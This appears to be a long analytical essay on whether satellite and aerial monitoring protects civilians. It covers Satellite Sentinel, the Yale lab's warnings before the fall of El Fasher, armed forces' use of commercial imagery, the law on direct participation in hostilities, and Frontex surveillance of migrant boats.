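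Amnesty's advocacy director said that an organisation might not want to publish a rigorous study of whether monitoring protects villages. If the study found no effect, releasing it would have little value. If it found a large one, perpetrators would learn from it that satellites were constraining them, and they might attack a watched village to prove otherwise. The director plainly thought such a study was possible, and pointed to public lists of damaged and undamaged villages that anyone could use. The argument against publishing may be too clever, since the Sudanese government showed no sign of caring about the site. But it is a reason to distrust a public record that consists mostly of what monitoring groups choose to report about themselves.

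Publicity without satellites has a slightly more encouraging record in Darfur. In a report on the scorched-earth campaign there, Bloodhound found that attacks and killings dropped suddenly in September 2003, as the UN's news service began to cover the region more. They dropped again at the end of March 2004, after a senior UN official compared Darfur with Rwanda and journalists took notice. Both drops have other possible explanations. The first coincided with a ceasefire, and attacks increased again in October. The second came days before another ceasefire, signed on 8 April, and by then the attackers had already destroyed many villages and had fewer left to attack.

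### The Satellite Sentinel Project

The Satellite Sentinel Project tried to fix some of the problems with Eyes on Darfur. It started on 29 December 2010, less than two weeks before the referendum in which southern Sudan voted for independence, to help prevent a return to civil war. The satellite company DigitalGlobe donated more than 300,000 square kilometres of images. A team at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, made up largely of students, compared them with reports from the ground, looking for preparations for attacks as well as destruction. The team published 28 reports before Harvard left the project in June 2012.

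In seven reports between January and April 2011, the analysts described Sudan's army preparing to take Abyei. They saw new all-weather roads running south from a divisional headquarters through areas without major oil production, which suggested that the army wanted to move heavy vehicles in the rainy season. They saw a fuelling station at an airstrip and, later, attack helicopters. They also reported that southern forces had broken the peace agreement by moving into the area. The general commanding the UN peacekeepers in Sudan publicly confirmed that both sides had militarised Abyei.

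On 19 May southern forces reportedly ambushed a northern convoy and its UN escort. Two days later the army seized Abyei town. The Harvard team concluded that the attackers had razed about a third of the town's homes and public buildings. Looters took 800 tonnes of food from UN and aid agency stores. The Satellite Sentinel Project's *Making the World a Witness* quotes the journalist Rebecca Hamilton, who called the invasion "perhaps the most clearly forecast crisis in history".

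The project counted this as an achievement, and it was a successful forecast, but the mission was to deter attacks. In Abyei, everybody who might have acted had the information and UN troops were in the area, but the army still went in. After Harvard left, the project forecast an offensive in South Kordofan, the Sudanese state next to Abyei. The Daily Beast's *Satellites Correctly Predict Military Campaign Against Civilians in Sudan* reports that this forecast was also accurate, but it too failed to prevent the attack.

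*While We Watched* (Raymond, Davies and colleagues, 2013), a review by the project's staff of their 18 months running it, concluded that the project had been unable to bring about timely or robust action by governments. The staff had hoped to change the consequences that armed groups and policymakers faced, but wrote that the evidence did not show they had succeeded. Charlie Clements of Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy made a stronger claim in his introduction to the project's report, writing that its staff had "changed the course of history".

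Raymond and colleagues gave several reasons. The first was that many people saw the project as biased against Sudan's government, a complaint they conceded had some merit. The Harvard team wrote the reports independently, but the Enough Project published them alongside its own policy demands, and both the Enough Project and the charity that paid for the work openly opposed Bashir. In March 2012 police arrested Clooney at a protest at the Sudanese embassy in Washington. A diplomat who received a satellite report under the same brand could easily mistake it for a campaign leaflet, even though the reports also documented violations by southern forces.

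Governments also had their own intelligence, including better satellites. If a classified assessment contradicted the project's report, officials would probably believe their own analysts, and the project would never find out. Its staff also could not learn what would have persuaded a government to intervene. Journalists were often more interested in Clooney and the technology than in the findings.

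The second theory of exposure assumes that governments fail to act because they don't know enough. If they already knew about the tanks at Abyei, better pictures could only work by embarrassing them into acting. That would take campaigners, but the campaigning made the pictures look partisan.

Raymond, who directed the project's operations, thought it changed how Sudan's army behaved. *'Anti-genocide paparazzi' monitor Sudanese conflict* (Marcus, 2012) reports his account of Sudanese troops who hid tanks under tarpaulins and waited for cloud cover before attacking. If he is right, the soldiers knew about the satellites and took them seriously, which is more than anyone has shown for Eyes on Darfur, but they responded by hiding. Clouds offer less cover now that radar satellites are common, but tarpaulins can still hide a good deal.

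People who work with satellite images disagree about whether the images have ever changed what an army does. Apogeo Spatial asked several of them around 2013. Einar Bjorgo, manager of UNOSAT, could name no government that had changed its military behaviour because of satellite images. Tim Brown of the research group GlobalSecurity.org hadn't seen a case either, and noted that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria had carried on despite many images of destruction and graves. Andy Dinville of DigitalGlobe disagreed. He argued that both Sudans had come to understand that they couldn't do whatever they wanted, and that Egypt's military had backed off a little from the crowds in Tahrir Square because it knew people were watching. But Tahrir Square in 2011 was full of television crews and phones, so that example is very weak evidence about satellites. DigitalGlobe sold satellite images, so it also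 had an interest in the answer.

### El Fasher

The siege and fall of El Fasher is the most thorough test of early warning so far. The Yale lab, which Raymond now runs, gave its first warning more than two years before the city fell.

In the summer of 2023 the lab was documenting the RSF's killing of Masalit civilians in West Darfur. The analysts concluded from the direction of the arson attacks and other satellite data that the RSF would try to encircle El Fasher. They expected that the army would be unable or unwilling to hold the city, and that its fall would bring mass killings of the Fur and Zaghawa people who had taken refuge there.

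Raymond briefed members of the UN Security Council privately in July 2023, and British diplomats asked him what could prevent a massacre. He suggested moving a rapid reaction brigade already deployed with the UN mission in South Sudan, because recruiting new peacekeepers would take too long. They had about four months before the rains ended and the roads became passable again for RSF pickup trucks. Raymond told the Council members that they probably wouldn't move the brigade, and they didn't.

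In November 2023 the lab judged that an assault on the city was imminent. The lab dates the start of the siege to April 2024, when it reported arson in nine villages to the west, and the city held out until October 2025. The lab was right about the attacker, the target and the victims, but early on the date. That is about as much as anyone could reasonably ask of a forecast, though an early warning can also let officials who don't want to act dismiss the analysts' warnings as false alarms.

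In 2023 the lab also warned that the RSF would target El Fasher and the displacement camps of Abu Shouk, Al Salaam and Zamzam. An earlier peacekeeping mission had created safe zones around such camps, some of which held hundreds of thousands of people. With the peacekeepers gone, Raymond described these zones as potential "kill boxes". Amnesty International's *A Refuge Destroyed* documents the RSF's large-scale assault on Zamzam from 11 to 13 April 2025, 21 months after the briefing. The lab's nearly 70 public reports didn't stop the siege of El Fasher. By the end, the RSF had surrounded the city with an earthen wall that trapped people trying to leave, so warnings were of little use to them.

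When El Fasher fell, RSF fighters killed, raped and detained civilians and posted their own videos of it. Two years earlier, the headline of The World's *Tracking atrocities in Sudan* (2023) had described war criminals as becoming "significantly less anonymous". That may well be true, but deterrence by exposure depends on attackers wanting to stay anonymous, and many at El Fasher evidently didn't.

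Raymond's testimony is one side of a dispute over what British officials did with the lab's information, and the officials might describe the same meetings differently. Whichever account is right, the governments that received the briefings knew what the lab had reported. The reports need not explain why the city held out for those 18 months, because the army and its allied militia were defending it.

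#### How many people died?

The UN human rights office concluded in 2026 that at least 6,000 people died in the first six days of the massacre in El Fasher. The Yale lab's figure is up to 60,000 deaths for October and November 2025.

These figures measure different things. The UN figure is a minimum and covers less than a week. Raymond's testimony cites it without describing how the office arrived at it. The lab's estimate covers a longer period and combines reports from people on the ground, UN figures, the work of Sudanese journalists and the 150 or more apparent piles of bodies in its satellite images. The estimate leaves out deaths before the city fell and deaths from hunger or disease.

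The longer period can't explain the whole gap. The UN's minimum implies a rate of 1,000 killings a day. At that rate, the total from the city's fall on 26 October to the end of November would be about 36,000. For the total to reach 60,000, either the RSF killed people faster than that for five weeks or the UN's minimum is far below the true number for the first six days. The second is quite possible, because investigators who count only confirmed deaths will miss most deaths in a city where few witnesses survive.

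The piles alone can't support the higher figure either, since 60,000 deaths spread over 150 piles would mean 400 bodies in each. The satellite images show that killing took place on a large scale, but the number must come mostly from the human sources, whose accounts outsiders can't easily check. Raymond's wording in the testimony is also unclear. He puts the toll at "at least as many as 60,000 people", which reads as both a minimum and a maximum, says that they "may have been murdered", and elsewhere calls the estimate conservative.

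A cautious reader could take 6,000 deaths as a firm lower limit for the first days and 60,000 as an informed estimate with very wide margins. The true toll may never be known precisely, because the RSF spent months burning and burying the dead, as later images showed. The UN's fact-finding mission concluded in February 2026 that the killings bore the "hallmarks of genocide", a crime the law defines by intent and not by a minimum number of victims.

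### Where exposure seems to have worked

Amnesty's own evaluators found two cases that were more hopeful. Nelson and Hernandez-Moreno (2011), in *Technology for Human Rights*, assessed 15 pilot projects that Amnesty had run with satellite images and mapping tools since 2008. Staff believed that the work in Chad, together with the efforts of local communities, had played a key part in preventing forced evictions from part of a city. In Sri Lanka, after the civil war ended in 2009, the government was holding about 300,000 civilians in camps. Amnesty and other groups ran a campaign, which included satellite images, that helped win them freedom of movement. News reports credited pressure from the US State Department, which had used Amnesty's analysis in a report on war crimes there.

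This evidence is weaker than it sounds. It rests on 31 interviews, many with people who had worked on the projects, and the evaluators admitted that they couldn't isolate the images' contribution. Most interviewees thought that satellite evidence could not act as a deterrent.

The successes have something in common that Darfur and Abyei lacked. Demolishing a neighbourhood or keeping people in a camp takes a government weeks or months, which leaves time for images to reach newspapers and then foreign ministries. The officials responsible can be identified and contacted, and they may want loans, trade or good relations with those complaining. A militia that burns a village overnight has none of these weak points, and a government fighting for its survival may no longer care about most of them. Exposure seems likely to work best against abuses that governments carry out slowly, as policy.

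### Warning the people instead

All of the projects so far depended on people far away being moved to act by what they saw. Another approach is to warn the people in danger and let them decide what to do. This depends much less on outside help, because a family that hears of an attack in time can leave without waiting for a Security Council vote.

Satellite Sentinel came close to protecting civilians from attack once, in 2011. On 23 September it reported that Sudanese troops were massing for an attack on Kurmuk, a town near the Ethiopian border, and timed the release for the morning news in East Africa. Marcus reports that some 1,500 civilians then escaped to Ethiopia. Some accounts also credit the project with preventing the attack, but the army captured Kurmuk at the beginning of November, about six weeks after the warning.

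The 1,500 people may be the best evidence that a satellite report got anyone out of danger. That evidence isn't conclusive, since residents could presumably see and hear signs of war themselves, and people were already fleeing the fighting in that part of Sudan. Staff heard that copies of their warnings had turned up in South Sudan, but Benjamin Davies, the project's deputy director of operations, told Marcus, "We don't directly warn anyone." Armed groups could also read the reports, and rebels captured a group of road workers soon after the project published images of the road the workers were building.

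The company Hala Systems built Sentry during the war in Syria to warn civilians directly of air attacks. Volunteers near air bases reported aircraft as they took off, and sensors along the way detected their sound. Software matched the sightings with the routes of earlier flights, estimated where and when a plane would arrive, and sent alerts by phone message and air-raid siren. Residents typically had only minutes of warning, which is long enough to reach a cellar.

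Sentry needed far fewer steps to get from a warning to safety than any satellite project. It could work even if the pilot didn't care about being watched and no foreign government acted. The system also got constant feedback on whether planes arrived where the software had predicted. The company has credited the warnings with a substantial fall in casualties. That is plausible, but the company was assessing its own product, so its estimate needs an outside check. A fair comparison is also hard to make, because sirens tend to go to the most heavily bombed towns, where people have already dug shelters and learned to listen for engines.

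The approach has limits that would have mattered in Darfur. A program can extrapolate the path of an aircraft that takes off from a known place, but men in pickup trucks can come from anywhere. Sentry also needed a network of volunteers on the ground who were willing to risk their lives, and people with somewhere to hide. In El Fasher, the RSF's wall had taken away the option to leave, which matters most in a ground attack.

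When peacekeepers fly surveillance drones, the organisation that sees an attack coming also has soldiers. In principle, it can respond without having to persuade a government to act, which Satellite Sentinel failed to do. In practice, its troops still need an order, a passable road and the will to fight. The UN mission in the Democratic Republic of Congo began flying unarmed drones over the east of the country in December 2013. Massacres around the eastern town of Beni began less than a year later, in October 2014, and went on for years.

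The killings around Beni show that putting the watcher and the soldier in the same organisation isn't enough to protect civilians. Abyei had already suggested this, because the peacekeepers there could see the build-up for themselves. The drones may still have helped patrols elsewhere, and the killers around Beni worked in dense forest, often at night, which are about the hardest conditions for an aerial camera.

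### Evidence for a later trial

Defenders of monitoring reasonably reply that a record made during an atrocity keeps its value even if nobody acts on it at the time. Raymond and colleagues ended their account of Satellite Sentinel with a version of this argument, writing that if policymakers and the public will not be rescuers, they will at least become witnesses. Foreign Policy's *Satellite Surveillance Can Trace Atrocities but Not Stop Them* (2020), an essay by a former aid worker in Darfur, makes the same distinction in its title. George Mason University's *Satellite imagery could aid in seeking justice for human rights violations* (2024) applies the argument to Sudan's current war.

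Images can provide some of the evidence a court needs. They can show between which dates a village burned, preserve traces that perpetrators later remove, and contradict an official denial. In the summer of 2011, when killing was reportedly still going on in Kadugli, the capital of South Kordofan, and no investigator could have gone there safely, Satellite Sentinel collected images of what appeared to be mass graves in the city. It gave evidence about the site to the International Criminal Court.

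Satellite images are weak evidence of who ordered an attack, which is usually the deciding question in the trial of a senior figure. Amnesty's evaluators found that very few staff thought the satellite work could end impunity by itself. Governments can also reject the images. Sri Lanka's government dismissed satellite images of attacks on civilians in 2009 as fake, although UNOSAT had analysed them. Evidence gathered by campaigners can also be challenged in court. Members of the Satellite Sentinel team argued in 2013 that if such projects were to submit evidence regularly, an independent organisation would have to verify it first.

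As of about 2013, the International Criminal Court had considered satellite images but had never formally admitted one as evidence. But in 2016 its prosecutors used satellite images of Timbuktu in the case against Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi, who pleaded guilty to destroying the city's shrines.

Some defenders argue that trials will deter the next attacker, which would bring prosecution back into the formula by raising q. Darfur is a hard case for this argument. The court issued a warrant for Bashir in March 2009, and Sudan still hadn't surrendered him when El Fasher fell. The court's first conviction for crimes in Darfur, of the Janjaweed leader Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, came on 6 October 2025, more than 20 years after the crimes. Less than three weeks later, the RSF, which grew out of the Janjaweed, took El Fasher.

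Trials are worth having whether or not they deter anyone, because survivors want them and a judgment makes denial harder. Deterrence and public warnings only work if images are published immediately, when attackers can see them too. Evidence for a trial can be released much later, so an analyst collecting it can withhold the coordinates of an occupied camp or an open escape route until attackers can no longer use them.

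## How do armed forces use monitoring against the people it covers?

There is fairly good evidence that armed forces that want satellite images of a war usually buy them or get them from an ally. Monitoring groups worry most that an armed group will read a human rights report and attack the people in it, but there is much less evidence of this. The best-known case, the capture of a Chinese road crew in Sudan in 2012, is suspected mainly because of its timing. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a commander who finds a target in a public report has no reason to tell anyone, and investigators can rarely reconstruct how an attacker chose a village.

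Armed forces can also steal images. Some don't need the images, because they can hide from satellites by knowing roughly what the satellites can see.

### The road crew in South Kordofan

In January 2012 Sudan's army was fighting the Sudan People's Liberation Movement-North (SPLM-N), a rebel group that held the Kauda Valley in the Nuba Mountains of South Kordofan. The Satellite Sentinel Project's *Siege* (2012), published on 25 January, warned that the army was encircling the valley. It reported that Sudanese road crews were, in one area, within 10 kilometres of finishing the roads the army needed to bring in heavy armour. It also quoted the state governor, Ahmed Haroun, who had said the previous October that the road projects would be "the weapon for defeating the enemies". The press release, the Enough Project's *Satellites Show Government of Sudan Paving Way for Final Assault* (2012),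 added that the roads pointed into the mountains from army-held areas.

Late on Saturday 28 January, the rebels attacked the camp of a Chinese company building a road in the state. A Chinese embassy official counted 29 workers abducted, 17 escaped and one missing, according to The World's *Chinese workers kidnapped by Sudan rebels in South Kordofan*. AFP's *Sudan army frees 14 'kidnapped' Chinese* (2012) reported Haroun's claim that the army had already freed 14 of them, which Chinese officials denied. The rebels released all 29 after 11 days, according to Radio Dabanga's *Chinese workers released* (2012).

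The rebels struck three days after analysts had publicly described road building as preparation for an assault on them. Raymond and colleagues write that the project released its early reports at about 7 a.m. East African time through news bureaus in the region, because it wanted people in danger to hear them. The rebels could easily have heard the same news. Radio Tamazuj's *Satellites show Sudan's plan to launch attack in South Kordofan* relayed the warning about the roads, though it is unclear whether the station did so before the attack.

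But the rebels hardly needed satellite images to find the road crews. The roads led towards territory they held, and a road crew is slow, noisy and easy to spot. Haroun had announced the purpose of the roads three months earlier. The analysts' warning described Sudanese crews and did not point to a camp of Chinese workers. It also isn't clear that the captured men were working on one of the roads in the images.

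The timing is also less striking than it looks. The project published 28 reports between late January 2011 and April 2012, so even if they had no connection to the fighting, an attack on a random day in that period would have had up to an 18% chance of falling within three days after one of them. Few of those reports can have concerned roads near Kauda, so a coincidence is somewhat less likely than that figure suggests. But people also tend to remember the attack that fitted a report and forget those that didn't.

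Apart from the timing, nobody seems to have produced any evidence that the monitoring led to the capture, such as a rebel's account of how the group chose the camp. Bradsher and Gettleman (2012), in *Sudan Rebels Are Said to Hold Road Crew From China*, treated the capture as a sign of the risks China runs by sending workers to unstable countries. The link is therefore an unconfirmed suspicion, and the rebels more likely saw the crew for themselves.

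The people behind the Satellite Sentinel Project worried about this kind of harm. In his introduction to the report on its pilot phase, Charlie Clements asked whether releasing "intelligence not even available to the antagonists" might lead to escalation or preventive strikes. Raymond and colleagues wrote that once they began predicting attacks, they had to weigh the consequences of publishing information about vulnerable people that the warring parties would also see.

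The Satellite Sentinel Project's *Chokepoint* (2012), published the day before the capture, is more worrying than *Siege*. It labelled apparent tanks, towed artillery and occupied vehicle positions in images, only two days old, of an apparent army base at Toroge. The base lay on the main route that refugees from South Kordofan took to the Yida camp in South Sudan, which then housed at least 24,000 people. The same information could help a family avoid the base or a rebel unit plan an attack on it. There's no sign that the rebels used it, but without the images they would have found the inside of a fortified base harder to see than a road crew.

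A mistaken report could be as dangerous as an accurate one. Brookings' *Satellite imagery augments power and responsibility of human rights groups* gives the example of analysts who misjudge the direction of an attack and cause people to flee into it. In 2011, the Satellite Sentinel team thought it had spotted a large body of infantry moving through a mountain pass towards a village. Raymond told the podcast *Click Here* that a colleague from a satellite company pointed out that the image showed longhorn cattle. If the team had published its first reading, somebody might have fired on the herders.

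### Buying images, or getting them from a friend

In January 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned Spacety, a Chinese company that operates radar satellites. The Treasury accused it of supplying a Russian firm, Terra Tech, with radar images of places in Ukraine to help the Russian mercenary group Wagner fight there. In April 2025 the State Department accused another Chinese company, Chang Guang Satellite Technology, of directly supporting attacks by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement that had been firing on ships in the Red Sea. Chang Guang called the accusation a fabrication.

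Wagner also seems to have bought images of Africa. In 2023 the news agency AFP described a contract from November 2022 under which a Wagner-linked company bought two of Chang Guang's satellites and the right to order more images. The images reportedly covered Ukraine and parts of Africa where Wagner operated, including Sudan and Mali. Rights groups have accused Wagner's fighters of massacring civilians in Mali, so this case is probably the closest to the situation of the villages that human rights groups watch.

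In 2026 Iran gained access to images that its own satellites may not have been able to provide. MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, combines commercial satellite images with AI and public data on aircraft and ships, according to Articles of War's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026). It published labelled images of American forces in the Middle East during the war. Villanueva (2026), in *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence*, cites reporting that US intelligence believes Iranian forces used the images to identify targets. This is the clearest reported case of an army choosing targets from public images, although the images showed military bases. SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) describes help from Iran's ally Russia.

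| Supplier and user | Who makes the claim | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Spacety and Wagner, 2023 | US Treasury | Ukrainian forces, in a war fought through inhabited towns |
| Chang Guang and the Houthis, 2025 | US State Department, denied by the company | American warships and international shipping, whose crews are civilians |
| MizarVision and Iran, 2026 | US intelligence, according to press reports | American bases |
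| Russia and Iran, 2026 | SatNews | American military facilities |

The Houthi case involves civilians most directly, because Houthi attacks have killed merchant sailors, though nobody seems to have publicly tied a particular death to a particular image. Wagner's battles in Ukraine wrecked whole towns, but the Treasury didn't connect the images to any one attack. The two Iranian cases concern only military targets.

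Most of the accusations against Chinese firms come from the American government, which has not released the intelligence behind them. It also buys commercial images for its own forces. In 2022 its spy satellite agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, signed contracts with BlackSky, Maxar and Planet that Articles of War describes as its largest commercial imagery effort. Villanueva notes that such images have reportedly helped with targeting and battlefield assessment in Ukraine. The accusations may still be true, but armies on several sides treat commercial images as ordinary military supplies, so a list of public accusations will leave out most of the trade.

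Buying satellite images is also more useful to an attacker than reading published reports, because a buyer can choose what to photograph and when. A human rights group reports on the places it is worried about, often days after the images were taken. An army that buys images can order one of a particular bridge for the next morning, and nobody living near the bridge will know. Intermediaries such as Terra Tech make it harder for a satellite company to know who the real customer is, or easier for it to avoid asking.

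Some belligerents steal access to other people's cameras and records. In January 2024 Ukraine's security service reported that Russia had hacked two security cameras in Kyiv, which residents had installed to make their buildings safer, and used them to observe air defences and infrastructure during a missile attack. Records stolen from aid agencies can be more dangerous than images because they contain names.

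### Hiding from the satellites, and hitting back

When there were fewer high-resolution satellites, fighters could time their killings to avoid them, Raymond told *Click Here* in 2023. There are now many more satellites, and a force that operates day and night will probably leave some trace. He also thought both sides in Sudan's current war knew they were being watched, but he had not found a way to measure whether that protected anyone.

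An armed group that hides its abuses from monitoring may be no better for civilians than one that doesn't care about being watched. A militia that stops burning villages may loot them instead, or take people away and kill them elsewhere. The villages will look untouched from above, and an analyst could report this as an improvement. Marx's program similarly missed most of the villages west of Kutum that raiders had wrecked without fire, though nothing suggests that those raiders were trying to avoid satellites.

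Publishing evidence also shows an army which of its activities revealed its plans. If analysts explain that they predicted an offensive from new roads and a fuelling station, commanders may hide such preparations next time. But if analysts leave out their evidence, readers have to take their conclusions on trust. Raymond described the problem as how to show alleged perpetrators that somebody sees them "without giving them an intelligence advantage", and he offered no general solution.

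Some evidence also suggests that monitoring provoked attacks. The political scientist Grant Gordon studied Amnesty's Eyes on Darfur project in a manuscript dated December 2015. According to *The Use of Geospatial Imagery in Myanmar for Mass Atrocity Prevention* (Calvet-Martínez, 2024), he found that violence increased in the monitored villages, both during the project and in later years. If that is right, Amnesty's monitoring made the villages less safe. The government or its militias may have wanted to show that they would not bow to foreign pressure, which is close to what Amnesty's advocacy director had feared.

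This finding deserves more weight than Amnesty's early claims of success because it comes from an attempt to measure the effect. But it concerns only 12 villages that were already in danger, and the attacks may have been coming anyway. The persistence of the violence is consistent with monitoring having led to the attacks, but also with the villages simply standing on valuable land. It is hard to explain as Amnesty noticing more damage while it was watching.

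### When satellite company staff become part of the fighting

Under the law of war, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they are directly involved in the fighting, as Articles of War explains. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) issued guidance on what counts as direct participation. An act has to meet all of these conditions:

- **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to damage a party's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
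- **Direct causation.** The harm follows from the act in a single step, or the act is an integral part of a coordinated operation that causes the harm.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The act's design is to support one party to the conflict and hurt another.

The United States takes a broader view, which includes some acts that effectively contribute to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations, even if they are not part of the combat itself. The table applies both views to four kinds of work. The third row is the hardest to classify, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about it.

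| What an employee does | ICRC guidance | Broader US view |
|---|---|---|
| Sells old images on standard terms | Protected | Protected |
| Publishes images of damage after a strike | Protected | Protected |
| Posts labelled images of one side's bases during the fighting | Probably protected, because no specific attack follows directly | Disputable |
| Sends a target's current position to a unit for a specific attack | Probably loses protection while doing so | Loses protection while doing so |

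Based on the public facts, Spacety's staff would probably not count as direct participants in hostilities under the ICRC's guidance. The Treasury described images, supplied through another firm, that helped Wagner's operations. It didn't describe a Spacety employee passing on a target for a particular attack. A government can impose sanctions for much less involvement than that.

The legal test for attacking machines differs from the test for attacking people. An army may attack a satellite, antenna or data centre only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. Destroying one satellite in a fleet of hundreds may not bring that advantage, because the others can take over its work. Destroying a ground station that serves the whole fleet might. The likelier lawful targets are therefore on the ground, near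 where people live and work. An attacker would also have to consider whether a loss of service could foreseeably kill or injure civilians elsewhere.

Villanueva argues that the company's label matters less than what it does, for whom and with what effect. His framework covers ties to a state, how processed the images are, whether they are tailored to an active war, whether the military uses them in operations, whether access is exclusive and what the provider knows. Most of these factors count against MizarVision. It labelled American military assets during the war, and once reports appeared that Iran was using its images, it could hardly claim not to know. Exclusivity counts in its favour because it posted the images publicly. Villanueva offers the framework as an analytic tool and doesn't claim that it is law.

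By the same reasoning, the Satellite Sentinel analysts were almost certainly not direct participants, even if the rebels did read *Siege*. The rebels would still have needed to choose the camp, plan the attack and carry it out, so the harm would not have followed in one step. The analysts had also published the warning for everyone, to protect civilians, rather than passing it to one side for an attack. Their partners' open opposition to the Sudanese government doesn't change this, because the test depends on what the act is designed to do, not on the politics of the person who does it.

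Most militias cannot reach analysts in Massachusetts or Hangzhou, but they can reach the people who send those analysts information from the ground. The law does not treat a resident as fighting for telling a foreign lab that shells hit the hospital, but a resident who tells a drone crew where a truck is parked may lose legal protection while doing so. A fighter who finds foreign numbers and photographs on somebody's phone at a checkpoint is unlikely to care which kind of report the person sent.

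### What the Yale lab held back at El Nahud

The Yale lab's report on the bombardment of El Nahud, West Kordofan, published on 17 November 2026, shows how analysts try to keep armed forces from using monitoring against civilians. Sudan's army was advancing on the town, and the lab confirmed that many civilians were still there. The lab reminded the army of its duty to take precautions and called on all parties to let civilians leave safely. It withheld the locations and images of the damage, citing the security of civilians.

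The lab doesn't appear to have explained the danger in more detail, but an air force that bombs a town it doesn't hold can't inspect the damage on the ground. A sharp, labelled image would show it which buildings it had hit and which were still standing. The forces in the town could use the same image to move their vehicles next to homes that hadn't been hit. Drones make this worse because armed forces can use them to act quickly on fresh information. The UN human rights office confirmed at least 2,230 civilian deaths in Sudan between January and October 2026, more than 1,630 of them in drone strikes, according to allAfrica's *Yale Lab Confirms Saf Strafing En Nahud, West Kordofan* (2026).

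Secrecy prevents other analysts from checking whether the damaged structures were homes or whether bombs caused the damage. It also lets the army deny the finding without having to explain a picture. Readers have to rely on the lab's reputation, which Radio Dabanga describes as a record of "unimpeachable accuracy". That reputation may be deserved, but the lab once mistook cattle for infantry, so outside checks are useful. Any analyst with enough money could order new images of El Nahud and search the town, so the secrecy mostly affects those who can't pay, such as local journalists and the residents' relatives.

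Even without images, the report would have helped anyone deciding whether it was safe to travel to the town. A few days earlier, videos of troops elsewhere in West Kordofan had encouraged false claims that the army had already entered it, but the lab described the army as still approaching.

The lab could still let others check some of its work. It could show the withheld images in confidence to another team, such as UNOSAT, which could then state publicly whether it agreed. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the danger passed and the lab released the images, anyone could confirm that they were the ones it had used in November, unaltered. The fingerprint would not show whether the lab had interpreted the images correctly.

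The lab has varied how much detail it publishes. In January 2026 it reported new earthworks around critical infrastructure and along the main exit routes from El Obeid, the capital of North Kordofan. It declined to give further operational details, again because of concern for civilians, according to allAfrica's *Possible Siege Preparations Around North Kordofan Capital, El Obeid* (2026). The Sudan Tribune's *Sudan army fortifies El Obeid as paramilitary forces mass for assault* (2026) reports that by the end of June the lab was publishing figures on the army's defences there, including at least 14 checkpoints and 51 kilometres of berms and trenches. The lab may have become more open because the RSF had by then encircled the city on three sides and could presumably see many of the berms for itself, but readers can only guess at its reasons.

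### Don't armies already know?

The main argument for publishing freely is that warring parties usually have better sources than any charity. They have drones, informants, captured phones and, in some cases, their own satellites. The rebels near Kauda could see the road crew, and the army that bombed El Nahud knew roughly where it had aimed. If this is generally true, withholding information mostly keeps it from civilians and aid workers.

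Only some belligerents already have the images they need. The United States and Russia have sophisticated satellites and are unlikely to learn much from a university lab's report on a place they are already watching. The rebels in South Kordofan had nothing comparable. The sales of images to Wagner and the alleged supply to the Houthis also suggest that some forces need more than they have. Even a force that has an image may not understand it. Villanueva notes that labels spare the user much of the analysis, and human rights analysts label the images they study.

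The size of the target probably matters even more than the army. Suppose a militia has a 20% chance of finding 500 displaced people hidden in a valley within a week, and a published image raises it to 60%, putting them in much greater danger. If the same 500 people are in a besieged town of 50,000, the militia already knows where they are, and the image adds almost nothing. The objection that images add little is therefore strongest for towns, large camps and roads, and weakest for small groups that have managed to hide. Aid workers most need help finding these hidden groups, which is why the Yale lab looks for signs of displaced people.

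Delaying the publication of images protects some people more than others. An image of a family on the move is nearly useless to an attacker after a few days, but an image of a hidden settlement may still be accurate months later. For hidden settlements, privately warning an aid agency is a better choice, although it depends on the agency keeping the location secret.

El Nahud falls between these cases. Both sides knew that civilians were in the town and that the army was bombing it, so publishing those facts gave neither side an advantage. The army may not have known which buildings it had hit, and the lab did not publish that information.

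## What happens when drones, cameras and forecasts follow people who flee?

People who escape a war zone are usually still watched, now often by governments that want to stop them. The central Mediterranean is the best-documented case. European border aircraft have found thousands of people there in unseaworthy boats, and Libyan forces have then taken many of them back to Libya. The flights have probably also saved lives. Much of the harm has come from decisions about who receives the information, but the choice and design of the tools also make some uses much easier than others.

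### Aircraft over the Mediterranean

Frontex, the EU's border agency, charters several planes and a drone from private companies to search the sea between Libya and Italy. The aircraft send live video to a control room in Warsaw, where staff decide whom to tell about a boat. They notify the rescue centres of nearby countries, which since 2018 have included Libya. If the staff judge that lives are in immediate danger, they also broadcast a mayday by radio. Every ship in range can hear it, and captains have a legal duty to help.

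Where a boat's passengers end up depends largely on who is told its location. Charity ships take people to a European port, while the Libyan coast guard takes them back to Libya, where many face detention and torture. A 2012 ruling of the European Court of Human Rights bars European states from pushing people back to Libya themselves, but Frontex still tells Libya where the boats are.

Human Rights Watch (2022) studied Frontex's flights with a research group that investigates violence at borders. In 2021, Frontex reported 433 aerial detections of boats carrying a total of 22,696 people. It issued 21 maydays in the 28 months from January 2020 to April 2022. At that rate, it would have issued about nine in 2021, or one for every 48 detections.

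*Airborne Complicity*, Border Forensics' account of its own research, describes how the team worked with little help from Frontex, which released 86 documents out of thousands. The researchers identified aircraft flying for the agency, then bought flight records for May 2020 to September 2022 from a website that collects the position signals aircraft broadcast. A search aircraft flies long, regular lines, so a tight loop or sudden U-turn suggests its operators are taking a closer look at something. The team wrote code to find these deviations and compared them with ship tracks, charities' logs, survivors' accounts and classified EU documents. Few receivers cover the part of the sea they studied, so the flight records have gaps.

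The researchers concentrated on 30 July 2021. Human Rights Watch describes what happened that day to a small wooden boat carrying about 20 men.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:20 | The drone turns sharply and flies a loop, probably over the boat. The charity ship Sea-Watch 3 is 30 nautical miles to the south, busy with a rescue. |
| 08:00 | The drone loops again, where the boat would have been if it had kept heading north. |
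| 12:28 | Sea-Watch 3, sailing north, comes upon a Libyan patrol boat intercepting a wooden boat in international waters, inside Malta's rescue area. |
| 23:34 | The patrol boat docks in Tripoli with 85 people from four boats. |

About seven hours passed between the first probable sighting and the interception. Sea-Watch 3 received no alert in that time, and three commercial ships in the area seem not to have changed course. Footage from a charity's plane shows the wooden boat trying to motor away from the patrol boat, which people don't usually do when rescuers arrive.

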